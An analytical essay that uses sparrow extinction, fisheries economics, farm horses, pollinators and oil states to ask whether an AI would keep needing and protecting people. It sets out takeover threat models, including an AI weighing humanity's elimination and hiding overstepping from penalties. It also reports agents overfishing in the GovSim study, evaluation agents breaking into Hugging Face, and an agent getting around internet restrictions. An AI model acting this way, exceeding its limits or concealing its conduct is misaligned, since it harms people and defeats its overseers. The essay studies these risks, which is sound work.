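Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good the robots get. Cotra would also like a graph of progress in robot hands, and says she would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robotics made no progress in the next few years. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, even if they weren't very good. The 2026 shipments are the beginning of such a rise. But Lee also cares about cost and repairs, and robots that greet visitors at amusement parks are weak evidence about either.

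Cotra and Lee would react differently if companies automated mines and chip factories with specialized machines but bought few humanoids. Cotra would see the number of people AI needs falling, whatever the machines looked like. Lee would see a sign that people were still essential, since someone would have to carry parts to the machines and fix them. Both could be right for a while if the number fell from tens of millions to hundreds of thousands and then stopped falling.

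The most useful evidence would come from workplaces that try to run without people. Cotra's forecast would look much more plausible if a chip factory or power plant ran for a year with nobody inside and robots handled the ordinary breakdowns, while Lee's would look much more plausible if highly automated plants still had to call in a technician every few days.

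## Whether an optimizer would notice the harm, wait, and bear its cost

Suppose AI still needs millions of people when it becomes able to harm them. Their usefulness will restrain it only if it knows that it depends on them, cares about the loss even if it comes later, and bears enough of the loss itself. The basic model assumes all three conditions, since its optimizer knows the production function, loses output as soon as it cuts too far, and bears the whole loss. People have often failed to meet one of these conditions, and in some of the best-studied cases they wiped out animals that were useful to them.

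### The sparrows that ate the insects

In 1955, while China was drafting a farm plan, farmers told Mao Zedong that sparrows were eating their grain. He put sparrows on a list of four pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Adult sparrows do eat grain, but in spring and summer insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of what their chicks eat, and many of those insects damage crops. The biologist Zhu Xi warned that Frederick the Great had tried to get rid of Prussia's sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests, and had to import new birds. Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people destroyed nests and banged pots to keep the birds in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. About two billion sparrows died within two years.

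In *Campaigning for Extinction*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how the campaign against sparrows affected harvests. They had no count of sparrows in each county, so they used environmental conditions to estimate how well each county suited them, and compared counties before and after the campaign began. Output had not been falling in the suitable counties beforehand. Afterwards, counties one standard deviation more suitable for sparrows lost an extra 5.3 percent of their rice and 8.7 percent of their wheat. Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did better in those counties. This fits insect damage better than drought, which would presumably have hurt all three crops.

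Frank and colleagues calculate that killing the sparrows caused 19.6 percent of the crop losses during the Great Famine of 1959–61 and about 1.95 million deaths, or 6.5 percent of the famine's total. The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for crops. When they pool the years from 1958 to 1961 and use the full range of scores for suitability to sparrows, the rise in mortality is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They find a clearer rise, of 5.1 deaths a year per 1,000 people, when they compare the more suitable half of counties with the rest. The government also demanded more grain from counties that had lost their sparrows, probably because it expected better harvests there, and Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the birds would have killed so many people without that mistake.

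Scientists had told the government what sparrows ate, but in 1960 a vice premier was still claiming that yields were growing steadily. Official statistics from those years exaggerated output because local officials had reason to report success. An AI that relied on reports from other AI systems could be misled in the same way if those systems were scored higher for reporting good results.

Mao gave in to the scientists in March 1960 and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the campaign's list of pests. Rice and wheat output recovered by about 1965. China reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though this is hard to confirm. An AI that had wiped out humanity would have no surviving population elsewhere from which to replace the people it had killed.

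A VoxDev summary of the study calls the campaign's apparent logic "not irrational on its face". In the basic model's terms, Mao was optimizing with the wrong production function, one that included the grain sparrows ate but not the grain they saved by eating insects. A more capable AI would presumably make fewer mistakes like this. It could also try a small cut first, but small trials can mislead. If one village had killed its sparrows, birds from the next village might have replaced them before the insects multiplied.

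An AI that understood how little it knew would have a reason to wait. Suppose it would gain 10 by getting rid of people if it could manage without them, and lose 10,000 if it couldn't. It should go ahead only if it thinks the chance that it needs them is below about one in a thousand. Fraser, Roberts and Brock, in *The economics of species extinction*, give the example of draining a wetland, which is expensive to reverse. The owner may later learn that the wetland was worth more than it seemed, so keeping it has an extra value that economists call option value. People would have a large option value for a cautious AI. But this protection depends on the AI being right about its own ignorance. If the true chance that it needed people were one in a hundred and it believed the chance was one in a million, it would go ahead.

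### Harvesting a species to extinction

An owner who knows exactly what a species is worth may still destroy it. Economists had long understood why fishermen with open access to the sea would catch too much, since any fish one of them spared would go to somebody else. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, showed that even a sole owner may make the most money by harvesting a species to extinction if the species grows slowly compared with other investments.

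Suppose the owner has a lake with a stock of S fish, and each year the stock grows by

G(S) = gS(1 − S/K),

where g is the maximum growth rate and K is the number of fish the lake can support. This is called logistic growth. With g = 10 percent and K = 100, a very small stock grows by almost 10 percent a year, a full lake doesn't grow at all, and growth is greatest at a stock of 50, when it adds 2.5 fish a year. Suppose also that each fish sells for 1 after costs, however many are left.

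The owner can catch one more fish and invest the money at the discount rate δ, or leave it in the lake, where it changes the yearly growth by G′(S). Diekert (2013), in *Lecture 7*, derives the general rule. With these assumptions, it tells the owner to fish until the two returns are equal:

G′(S) = g(1 − 2S/K) = δ, which gives S = (K/2)(1 − δ/g).

The table assumes that the owner starts with a full lake and can catch fish as quickly as she likes. The fourth column is the sum of what she earns by fishing the stock down to its best level and the present value of all later catches.

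| Discount rate | Best stock | Catch per year after that | Total value | Value of catching every fish now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 2.4 | 180 | 100 |
| 5% | 25 | 1.9 | 112.5 | 100 |
| 8% | 10 | 0.9 | 101.25 | 100 |
| 10% or more | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At 10 percent interest, the money from selling all 100 fish earns the value of 10 fish a year, four times the most the lake could supply in a year. Even an owner who knew everything about fish would therefore sell them all.

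At 8 percent she keeps ten fish, but keeping them is worth only 1.25 to her. If she could get more than that by draining the lake for farmland, the fish would die too. Fraser and colleagues describe how Swanson (1994) extended Clark's model to land animals such as elephants, which survive only if keeping them pays as well as other investments. Slow-growing species are at risk because people come to see them as an "inferior asset".

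Clark's result is weaker when the last few animals are hard to find. Diekert points out that the last fish of most species would be far too expensive to catch, although fish that swim in tight schools get no harder to catch as they become scarce. In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, Sinn (1982) similarly objects to the claim that extinction may be best for society if a species grows slowly enough. He finds that, under a standard assumption about harvesting, even a very slow-growing species should survive. According to Fraser and colleagues, many researchers therefore doubt that hunting or fishing often causes extinction by itself, and more often blame it in combination with habitat loss. But rarity can also make extinction more likely, because collectors may pay more for the last few birds.

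The size of the starting stock can also matter. Some species die out once their numbers fall below a certain level. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proves that if the stock starts just above that level, extinction can be the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate, because rebuilding the stock takes so long. But if each extra fish caught in a year is worth less than the one before, an owner who starts with a large stock may conserve it even at a discount rate above its maximum growth rate. Tacit know-how could work similarly. If a war had left barely enough chip engineers to train the next generation, an AI might do better to use their remaining working years than to rebuild the profession.

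An AI would usually gain from people's work rather than from catching them, but it would face the same choice whenever it could profit now by reducing their ability to work later. Suppose it could save 10 today by closing its training program for technicians, but would then lose 1 a year forever. At a discount rate of δ, those losses are worth 1/δ today, so the AI gains by closing the program if δ is above 10 percent. Overworking people, poisoning their water and neglecting the power lines to their homes also trade a gain now for losses later.

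The rate at which an AI would discount future returns depends on what else it could do with its resources, as well as on how patient it is. If it could double its machines every year, a training program that returned 10 percent would look like a bad investment, even to an AI that cared about output in a million years as much as output today. It would build machines first and expect to have far more to spend later.

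Complementarity works against this, because more machines make the people who run them more valuable. Diekert's rule includes such gains. If the price of fish rises by 8 percent a year and the discount rate is 10 percent, growth only has to supply the remaining 2 percent, so the best stock is 40 instead of zero. A fast-growing AI would likewise have good reason to train people if it expected to need them for as long as it kept growing, but much less reason if it expected a substitute within a few years.

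### When the deadline is close

If the owner has to give up the lake at the end of the year, she should leave no fish in it, whatever the discount rate. In *The structure of optimal solutions for harvesting a renewable resource*, Upmann and Gromov (2023) find that when an owner's income is proportional to the catch, the best plan may be to harvest as fast as possible until nothing is left, to wait and then harvest as fast as possible, or to settle at an intermediate level. With a fixed end date, the best plan depends partly on how far away that date is.

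An AI with a deadline would have reason to provide less human upkeep as the date approached. Suppose training a technician takes two years, and repairing a power line uses 12 units of output but prevents a loss of 1 unit a month. An AI whose objective counted output for only the next 18 months would stop training technicians but would still repair the line. With 11 months left, it would stop repairing the line too. It would keep providing food for longer, since hungry people soon stop working, but it might stop that as well near the end.

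An AI may have a deadline even if nobody wrote one into its objective. If it expects people to replace it next spring with a newer model that has different goals, it gains nothing from an investment that pays off in summer. A short deadline also gives an AI less reason to attempt a long and risky takeover, much as Heninger argued about AIs without long-term goals. Such an AI could still do careless damage while finishing its task.

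### Ten agents and one loss

Suppose an agent can gain 10 by doing something that causes a total loss of 60, such as polluting a river that supplies both workers and factories. If the agent is alone, it bears the whole loss and ends up 50 worse off, so it refrains. If ten agents share the loss equally, the polluter loses only 6 and comes out 4 ahead. Each of the ten has the same reason to pollute, and if they all do, each gains 10 and loses 60. With these figures, polluting becomes profitable for an individual agent once at least seven agents share the loss.

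Even if every agent in this example knows exactly what the river is worth and cares about the distant future, that doesn't help, because most of the loss each one causes falls on others. *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture* (Smith, 1975) explains the extinction of mammoths and mastodons in this way. Nobody owned the animals, so a hunter who spared one had no claim to it later. Mammoths were also easy to hunt, valuable to kill and slow to mature, which made them a poor investment by Clark's standard.

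People have sometimes solved the problem by letting someone profit from keeping the animal alive. Hunters nearly wiped out the vicuña, a relative of the llama with very fine wool, but it recovered after local communities got the right to shear the animals and sell the fiber. Fraser and colleagues take this example from a 2021 review by the economist Partha Dasgupta. In the river example, the agents could agree to fine polluters, and any fine above 4 would be enough if they could catch them. If the ten agents were copies with a shared objective, each would count the full 60 and no fine would be necessary.

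Competition among AIs could help or hurt people. AIs that compete for workers may bid up wages and make it easier for people to leave an AI that mistreats them. But the more AIs depend on the same air, schools or public trust, the smaller the share of the damage each one bears when it harms them.

A powerful agent may also be able to pass the loss on to others. When the harvest failed in the counties that had lost their sparrows, China's government kept collecting grain and left the farmers with less. This delayed the state's own losses while people starved. Similarly, an AI with first claim on the electricity could damage the grid for years before its own data centers lost power.

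### Language models with a shared lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether groups of AI agents protect a resource they all need. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same language model fish in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the agents can't catch anything more. Two other versions, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

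Together, the agents could take 50 tons a month (10 tons each) without shrinking the stock. The survival rate is the share of the 15 runs (five per version) in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
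| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 1.0 | 20 |

Seven other models in the main comparison also had a survival rate of zero. Agents that emptied the lake in the first month badly damaged their own scores by destroying something they needed. They ended up with 20 tons each, when they could have had 120 over the year.

Much of this looks like a lack of knowledge. When Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory stating how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock, the resource lasted four months longer on average. The resource also lasted longer with models that did well on separate tests of working out that limit. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch no more than 30 percent of the time when they had to choose without a group discussion.

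Sharing the stock also gives each agent a reason to overfish. If someone catches one extra ton, 49 tons remain instead of 50, and they grow to 98 instead of 100. To restore the stock, the group has to catch 2 tons less the next month. A lone fisherman would lose 2 tons to gain 1, but when five agents share the loss equally, the one who overfishes gains 1 and loses only 0.4. Restraint is then in an agent's interest only if the others would respond to overfishing, for instance by taking more themselves. Piatti and colleagues also had four GPT-4o agents run the simulation for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate was 33.3 percent, compared with 53.3 percent in the ordinary runs. Talking helped, since the agents that usually did best overused the resource by 22 percent when they couldn't communicate.

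These models are more than two years old, and newer ones are much better at this kind of reasoning, so ignorance is probably a smaller problem now. But better reasoning wouldn't change the incentives. An agent that understood the game perfectly would also see that it ends after 12 months. The group could take 50 tons a month for 11 months, then empty the lake by taking all 100 tons in the last month, for a total of 650 tons instead of 600.

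Later work has kept the same setting. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) again uses groups of five agents and the added sentence about the sustainable limit, on the theory that agents may overfish because they can't predict the long-term consequences. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) examines whether agents can change their own rules as the resource runs out. It cites other studies from 2025 and 2026 on sanctions, reputation and elected leaders among language-model agents. Sanctions and reputation make an agent that overfishes bear more of the loss, which the added sentence doesn't do.

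### What the Hugging Face attack cost, and whom

A case from July 2026 tests whether goodwill, the input that people can withdraw when AI treats them badly, would restrain AI agents. Agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation went beyond their limits and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

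The attack hurt OpenAI. In August the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, September 2026). A US senator also opened an investigation (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, September 2026).

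The agents had damaged something that AI development needs, but their own objective probably didn't account for that loss. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they cared about a score in July, and a pause in August would not have lowered it. The pause affected OpenAI and models still in training. Even an agent that cared about those models might have reasoned that hundreds of others would carry out the attack without it. This is an inference from the timing and apparent motive, and some agents may have considered how people would react but expected nobody to notice.

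The loss did matter to OpenAI, which has to deal with customers and governments for years. Goodwill gave the company a reason to restrain its agents, but this protected people only as far as the company was able to restrain them. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that on September 20 an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) instead connects the pause to incidents during the summer. If the September 20 incident was the cause, the measures OpenAI took in August had not been enough.

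OpenAI could try to make agents take the loss into account by lowering their scores in training whenever they overstepped. But it could penalize only what it detected, so the agents might learn to hide the overstepping, as the water system in the earlier example improved its reports instead of its service. An AI with goals that lasted for years would have more reason than the July agents to avoid a pause in training and to conceal anything that might cause one.

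## What happened to horses, pollinators and taxpayers when substitutes arrived

Even an AI that foresaw and fully bore every loss from harming people would stop needing them once something else did their work more cheaply. This has happened to farm horses, to birds that ate crop pests and, according to some political scientists, to taxpayers in countries with oil, though never to people as a whole.

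### Eighty years of trains and more horses

Trains were running in the United States by the 1830s, yet the number of horses and mules on farms kept rising until about 1920. The horse and mule numbers are census counts from USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* and exclude Alaska and Hawaii.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 |
| 1860 | 7.4 |
| 1880 | 12.2 |
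| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1959 | 2.9 |

Railways took over long-distance freight, but horses still had to haul goods to and from the stations. Stravaganza's *Horses at work in USA* (2011), a post on a history blog, says that new technology in the late nineteenth century created more work for horses. Much of the increase reflects population growth, though. The US population rose from about 17 million in 1840 to 76 million in 1900, while the number of farm horses and mules per person rose only from about 0.25 to 0.28.

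Cars didn't reduce the horse population immediately either. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 and its first tractor in 1917, and Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the horse population's peak to 1920. Farms had about 246,000 tractors that year and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, by which time tractors outnumbered horses and mules, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Counts of farm horses may miss an earlier decline in towns, because nearly 3 million horses lived off farms in 1900, according to census figures reprinted in Roberts's *Number And Value Of Horses*.

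An economist in 1910 would have had seventy years of evidence that horses and engines were complements. But none of those engines could plow a small farm cheaply, so the evidence couldn't show what would happen to horses once an engine could.

### How the horses disappeared

*The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that the number of these animals fell by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, by 46 percent in the next ten years, and by more than 57 percent in the eight years after that. The yearly decline therefore sped up from just under 3 percent to about 6 percent and then about 10 percent.

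If a horse lives for 25 years, about 4 percent of a constant population dies each year. Farmers could have produced the early decline just by breeding fewer foals, but not the faster decline that came later. In 1940, the number of horses and mules slaughtered by animal-food plants equaled 6 percent of that year's decline. By 1956 the figure was 49 percent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats.

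Tractors first replaced horses in pulling large machines that needed several animals. Horses and mules lasted longest on light planters and cultivators, especially on small cotton and tobacco farms in the Southeast. A 1943 study in the South found that tractors could cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half compared with mules, but a small farm couldn't spread the price of a tractor over enough acres. This protected the animals less as farms merged. In 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still worked their animals did so on fewer than ten days a year.

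### Are people like horses?

Wassily Leontief, after whom economists named the production function with fixed proportions, thought computers might do to human workers what tractors had done to horses. Conversable Economist's *Automation and job loss* (2016) quotes him writing in 1982 that machines had already displaced human muscle and were beginning to do mental work, so human labor might not remain the principal factor of production. Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, explicitly compared workers to horses and said tractors had replaced all the horses. This was an exaggeration, since American farms still had 2.9 million horses and mules in 1959, but tractors were clearly replacing them.

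Unlike horses, people can own shares in the machines, vote for parties that promise to support them, and learn new jobs. Horses' owners also controlled how many were bred. But learning a new job helps only while there are jobs that machines can't do more cheaply, and property and votes protect people only if someone enforces their rights. The history of horses is therefore better evidence of how substitutes affect demand for workers than of how those workers end up.

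People also found another use for horses, and many Americans now keep them because they enjoy riding. *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, an undated web page, puts the current number of horses at about 10.3 million, up from a low of just over 3 million horses and mules in 1960. The recovery may be smaller than it looks, because the older figures cover farms and the newer one may cover horses everywhere.

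These owners want horses for their own sake, or at least for the pleasure of having them around. In the basic model's terms, horses went from an input to part of the objective. An AI whose objective leaves people out would have no similar reason to bring people back.

### A coffee farm that changed its crop

Bees on a Costa Rican farm stopped being useful, even though no one had invented a better way to pollinate coffee. In *Economic value of tropical forest to coffee production*, Ricketts, Daily and colleagues (2004) measured how much the farm, Finca Santa Fe, gained from wild bees in nearby forest. At each site, they pollinated some branches on five coffee plants by hand and left others to the bees.

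Near the forest, adding pollen by hand did not raise yields, so the bees were already doing enough. About a mile away, it made the seeds 8.3 percent heavier and the number of fruits per flower 11.5 percent higher. Multiplying the two effects gives a gain in yield of about 20.8 percent. For the part of the farm that depended on two patches of forest, Ricketts and colleagues calculated

480 hectares × 3.7 fanegas per hectare × $34.75 per fanega ≈ $62,000 a year,

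where a fanega is 200 liters of coffee berries. That was about 7 percent of the farm's income. The estimate falls to $30,000 if even very small patches of forest can supply enough bees, because the two large patches then matter less.

The farm didn't own the forest and paid nothing for the bees' pollination. If the forest's owners had cleared the same area, they could have earned about $24,000 a year from cattle or $130,000 from sugar cane, at average local returns. The sugar figure is probably too high, because the remaining forest was usually on worse farmland than the land already cleared. Even so, the pollination wasn't clearly worth more than the alternatives.

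Coffee prices were low during the study, and in 2002 the managers considered abandoning part of the farm. The ecologist Douglas McCauley reported in *Nature* in 2006 that the farm had since replaced its coffee with pineapple, which doesn't need pollinators. The farm therefore no longer benefited from the bees' ability to raise coffee yields by a fifth.

The bees' protection depended on how much the farm could earn from another crop. Suppose coffee brings in 100 with bees and 93 without them. If pineapple would bring in 90, the farm would stay with coffee, and losing the bees would cost it 7. If pineapple would bring in 98, the farm would switch crops after losing the bees, and the loss would be only 2. If pineapple would bring in 105, the farm would switch even with the bees there, so losing them would cost it nothing.

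An optimizer can therefore escape its dependence on an input by changing what it makes. Finca Santa Fe grew coffee only to earn income. Similarly, an AI whose goal was to get as much computation as possible might need chip engineers only while it used the most advanced chips. If it could make older, simpler chips by itself, it might get more computation by building many of those. A list of jobs that machines can't do wouldn't show whether an AI could stop needing those jobs done.

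Bees remained useful to coffee growers in general despite one farm's decision, and they are safer when many independent growers benefit from them than when only one does. *Interacting pest control and pollination services* (Martinez Salinas, 2022) describes an experiment on 30 Costa Rican coffee farms in which keeping both birds and bees away reduced yields by 24.7 percent. The combined benefit of birds and bees was greater than the sum of their separate benefits.

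### Should conservationists rely on usefulness?

McCauley used cases like this to argue that conservationists should protect nature for its own sake. He thought relying on nature's economic value meant betting against human ingenuity, because people have always looked for substitutes for what nature provides.

Reid, Mooney and colleagues (2006) replied in *Nature* that conservation had mostly relied on nature's intrinsic value and that this had been "manifestly insufficient". They argued that people's need to survive often outweighs such considerations, especially in the poorest regions. Costanza (2006) also replied in *Nature*, and in a later paper he and his coauthors wrote that restoring ecosystems for the services they provide is a way of using human ingenuity rather than betting against it. These are good arguments for using economic value as one reason among several, but they don't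 help a species that is protected only because it is useful.

Whether wild bees are worth keeping also depends on what the substitute costs. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* gives the example of California almond growers, who rent honeybees for about $450 per acre of almonds. Land there can cost $25,000 an acre. At 5 percent interest, an acre set aside for wild bees costs $1,250 a year, so its bees would have to pollinate almost three acres of almonds to justify the expense.

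One company that spent $10 million a year on honeybees tried a native species, the blue orchard bee. It enclosed eight hectares in netting, planted flowers the bees liked, controlled the mice and toads that ate the bees, and began breeding bees that wouldn't stray. The company's need for pollinators led it to develop a new kind of livestock but did little for wild habitat.

Even without a substitute, an optimizer may need only a small amount of something very useful. *Putting a Price on Ecosystem Services*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes strips of trees beside a stream that keep pollution out of the water. If the first 40 feet remove three-quarters of the pollution, and each further 40 feet remove three-quarters of what is left, 200 feet remove 99.9 percent, which leaves almost no reason to keep a wider strip. Similarly, if a thousand technicians could prevent nearly all of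 an AI's breakdowns, it would have almost no reason to keep a second thousand.

### Birds after pesticides

People found substitutes for birds as a way to control insects, but went on protecting birds. *Betting against Human Ingenuity* (Kronenberg, 2015) reports that researchers published more than 1,000 works on the economic value of birds between 1880 and 1920. The researchers examined birds' stomach contents to work out how much damage birds prevented by eating insects and how much they caused by eating crops. Their findings helped end some government bounties for killing birds.

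In the 1930s, industrial pesticides began to control insects more cheaply and reliably than birds did. The economic case for protecting birds collapsed, but Kronenberg writes that other arguments had developed by then and kept birds protected. People who enjoyed watching birds, for example, had a reason to protect them that didn't depend on pest control. Frank Chapman, who had written a report on birds' economic value in 1903, also wrote bird guides and started the Christmas Bird Count, an annual survey by volunteers.

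The pesticides still hurt the birds, many of which came to sprayed fields to feed. Nobody had to want fewer birds for this to happen, just as nobody in Critch's story of the automated companies has to want people dead.

### Governments with oil money

Some argue that oil makes governments less answerable to their citizens because they depend less on taxes. If a government gets all its revenue from taxes and half of its taxpayers refuse to pay, it loses 50% of its revenue. If oil supplies 80% of the revenue, the same refusal costs it only 10%. *The Intelligence Curse* extends this argument to AI.

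The political scientist Michael Ross tested the claim in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other factors. He found some support for three explanations. Oil states could tax people less and spend more on them, which may reduce people's demand for a say in government. They could also spend more on security forces. And oil wealth didn't bring the changes in work and education that tend to accompany democracy.

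Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that comparisons between countries can mislead, because an oil state might have been undemocratic even without oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and asked whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such general tendency, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

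Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using the same data. They argued that before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then took control of their oil industries, so the harm to democracy should appear only afterward. When Andersen and Ross separated the periods, they found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies since about 1980.

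This fits the theory well, since taxpayers lose bargaining power only when the oil money reaches the government. But Andersen and Ross split the data after seeing Haber and Menaldo's result, so the pattern they found is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. Many oil states are also in the Middle East, and the reasons few countries there became democratic in those decades may have little to do with oil.

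If Andersen and Ross are right, oil mainly helps existing dictatorships last. Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, and it has remained one. That is some reason for people to secure political rights before AI makes their taxes unnecessary.

Losing bargaining power hasn't always made people poor. Several Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously with oil money while denying them much political power. In countries such as Qatar, migrants do most of the work and the economy could run without citizens' labor, yet the migrants have often lived worse than the citizens. Many have lived under rules that made it hard to change employers.

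The comparison between oil states and AI is limited in two ways. Oil revenue replaces people's taxes but not their work as soldiers, officials or engineers, which AI might also replace. The rulers of oil states also have relatives and fellow citizens they may care about, while a misaligned AI might have no such ties.

### When being replaced is good news

Whales were in danger because they were useful. In the mid-nineteenth century, Americans burned whale oil in lamps. Kerosene made from petroleum became a cheap alternative after 1859, and demand for whale oil as lamp fuel fell. This made whaling less profitable, but American whaling also declined because whales had become harder to find and the Civil War destroyed part of the fleet.

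The relief didn't last. Corset makers still used baleen, the flexible plates in some whales' mouths. In the early twentieth century, manufacturers began to harden whale oil into fat for margarine and soap. Faster ships and explosive harpoons also let whalers catch species that had been too quick for them. Whalers killed nearly 3 million large whales over the century. For most of this period nobody owned the whales, and in Clark's model even a sole owner would find them a poor investment because they reproduce slowly.

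Horses benefited from a new use because riders want them alive, but whalers had to kill whales to get the oil. Countries agreed to suspend commercial whaling only in 1982, when vegetable oils and other products had replaced most of what whales supplied and few companies still made money from whaling. When a group is harmed because it is useful, protection may be easier to win after a substitute arrives.

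A machine could likewise free people whom an employer forces to work. But unlike whales, which could feed themselves once the ships left, these workers would need land or an income. If the AI that released them also controlled the farmland, they might be no better off.

### Time, other uses and earlier protections

The speed of replacement matters because employers can cut jobs slowly without dismissing anyone. If people work for 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, about 2.5 percent retire each year. Employers could cut jobs at that rate by not replacing retirees, though they would have to stop hiring young people. Horse numbers fell at close to this rate before 1940, but in the 1950s they fell by 10 percent a year. If jobs disappeared that fast, most workers would lose theirs before retirement.

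Other uses protect a replaced party only if they require it to live well and there is enough demand for them. Riding gave some horses a comfortable life, but it didn't restore the 25 million jobs horses had in 1920. People might still find work as athletes, caregivers or entertainers after AI took over the power plants, if they had human customers with money to spend.

Protections won while a group is useful can survive after it stops being useful, as they did for birds, but they need supporters who have other reasons to defend them. Norway's citizens could already vote out their government before it had oil. Horses had no comparable power in 1900, even though American farms could not have run without them.
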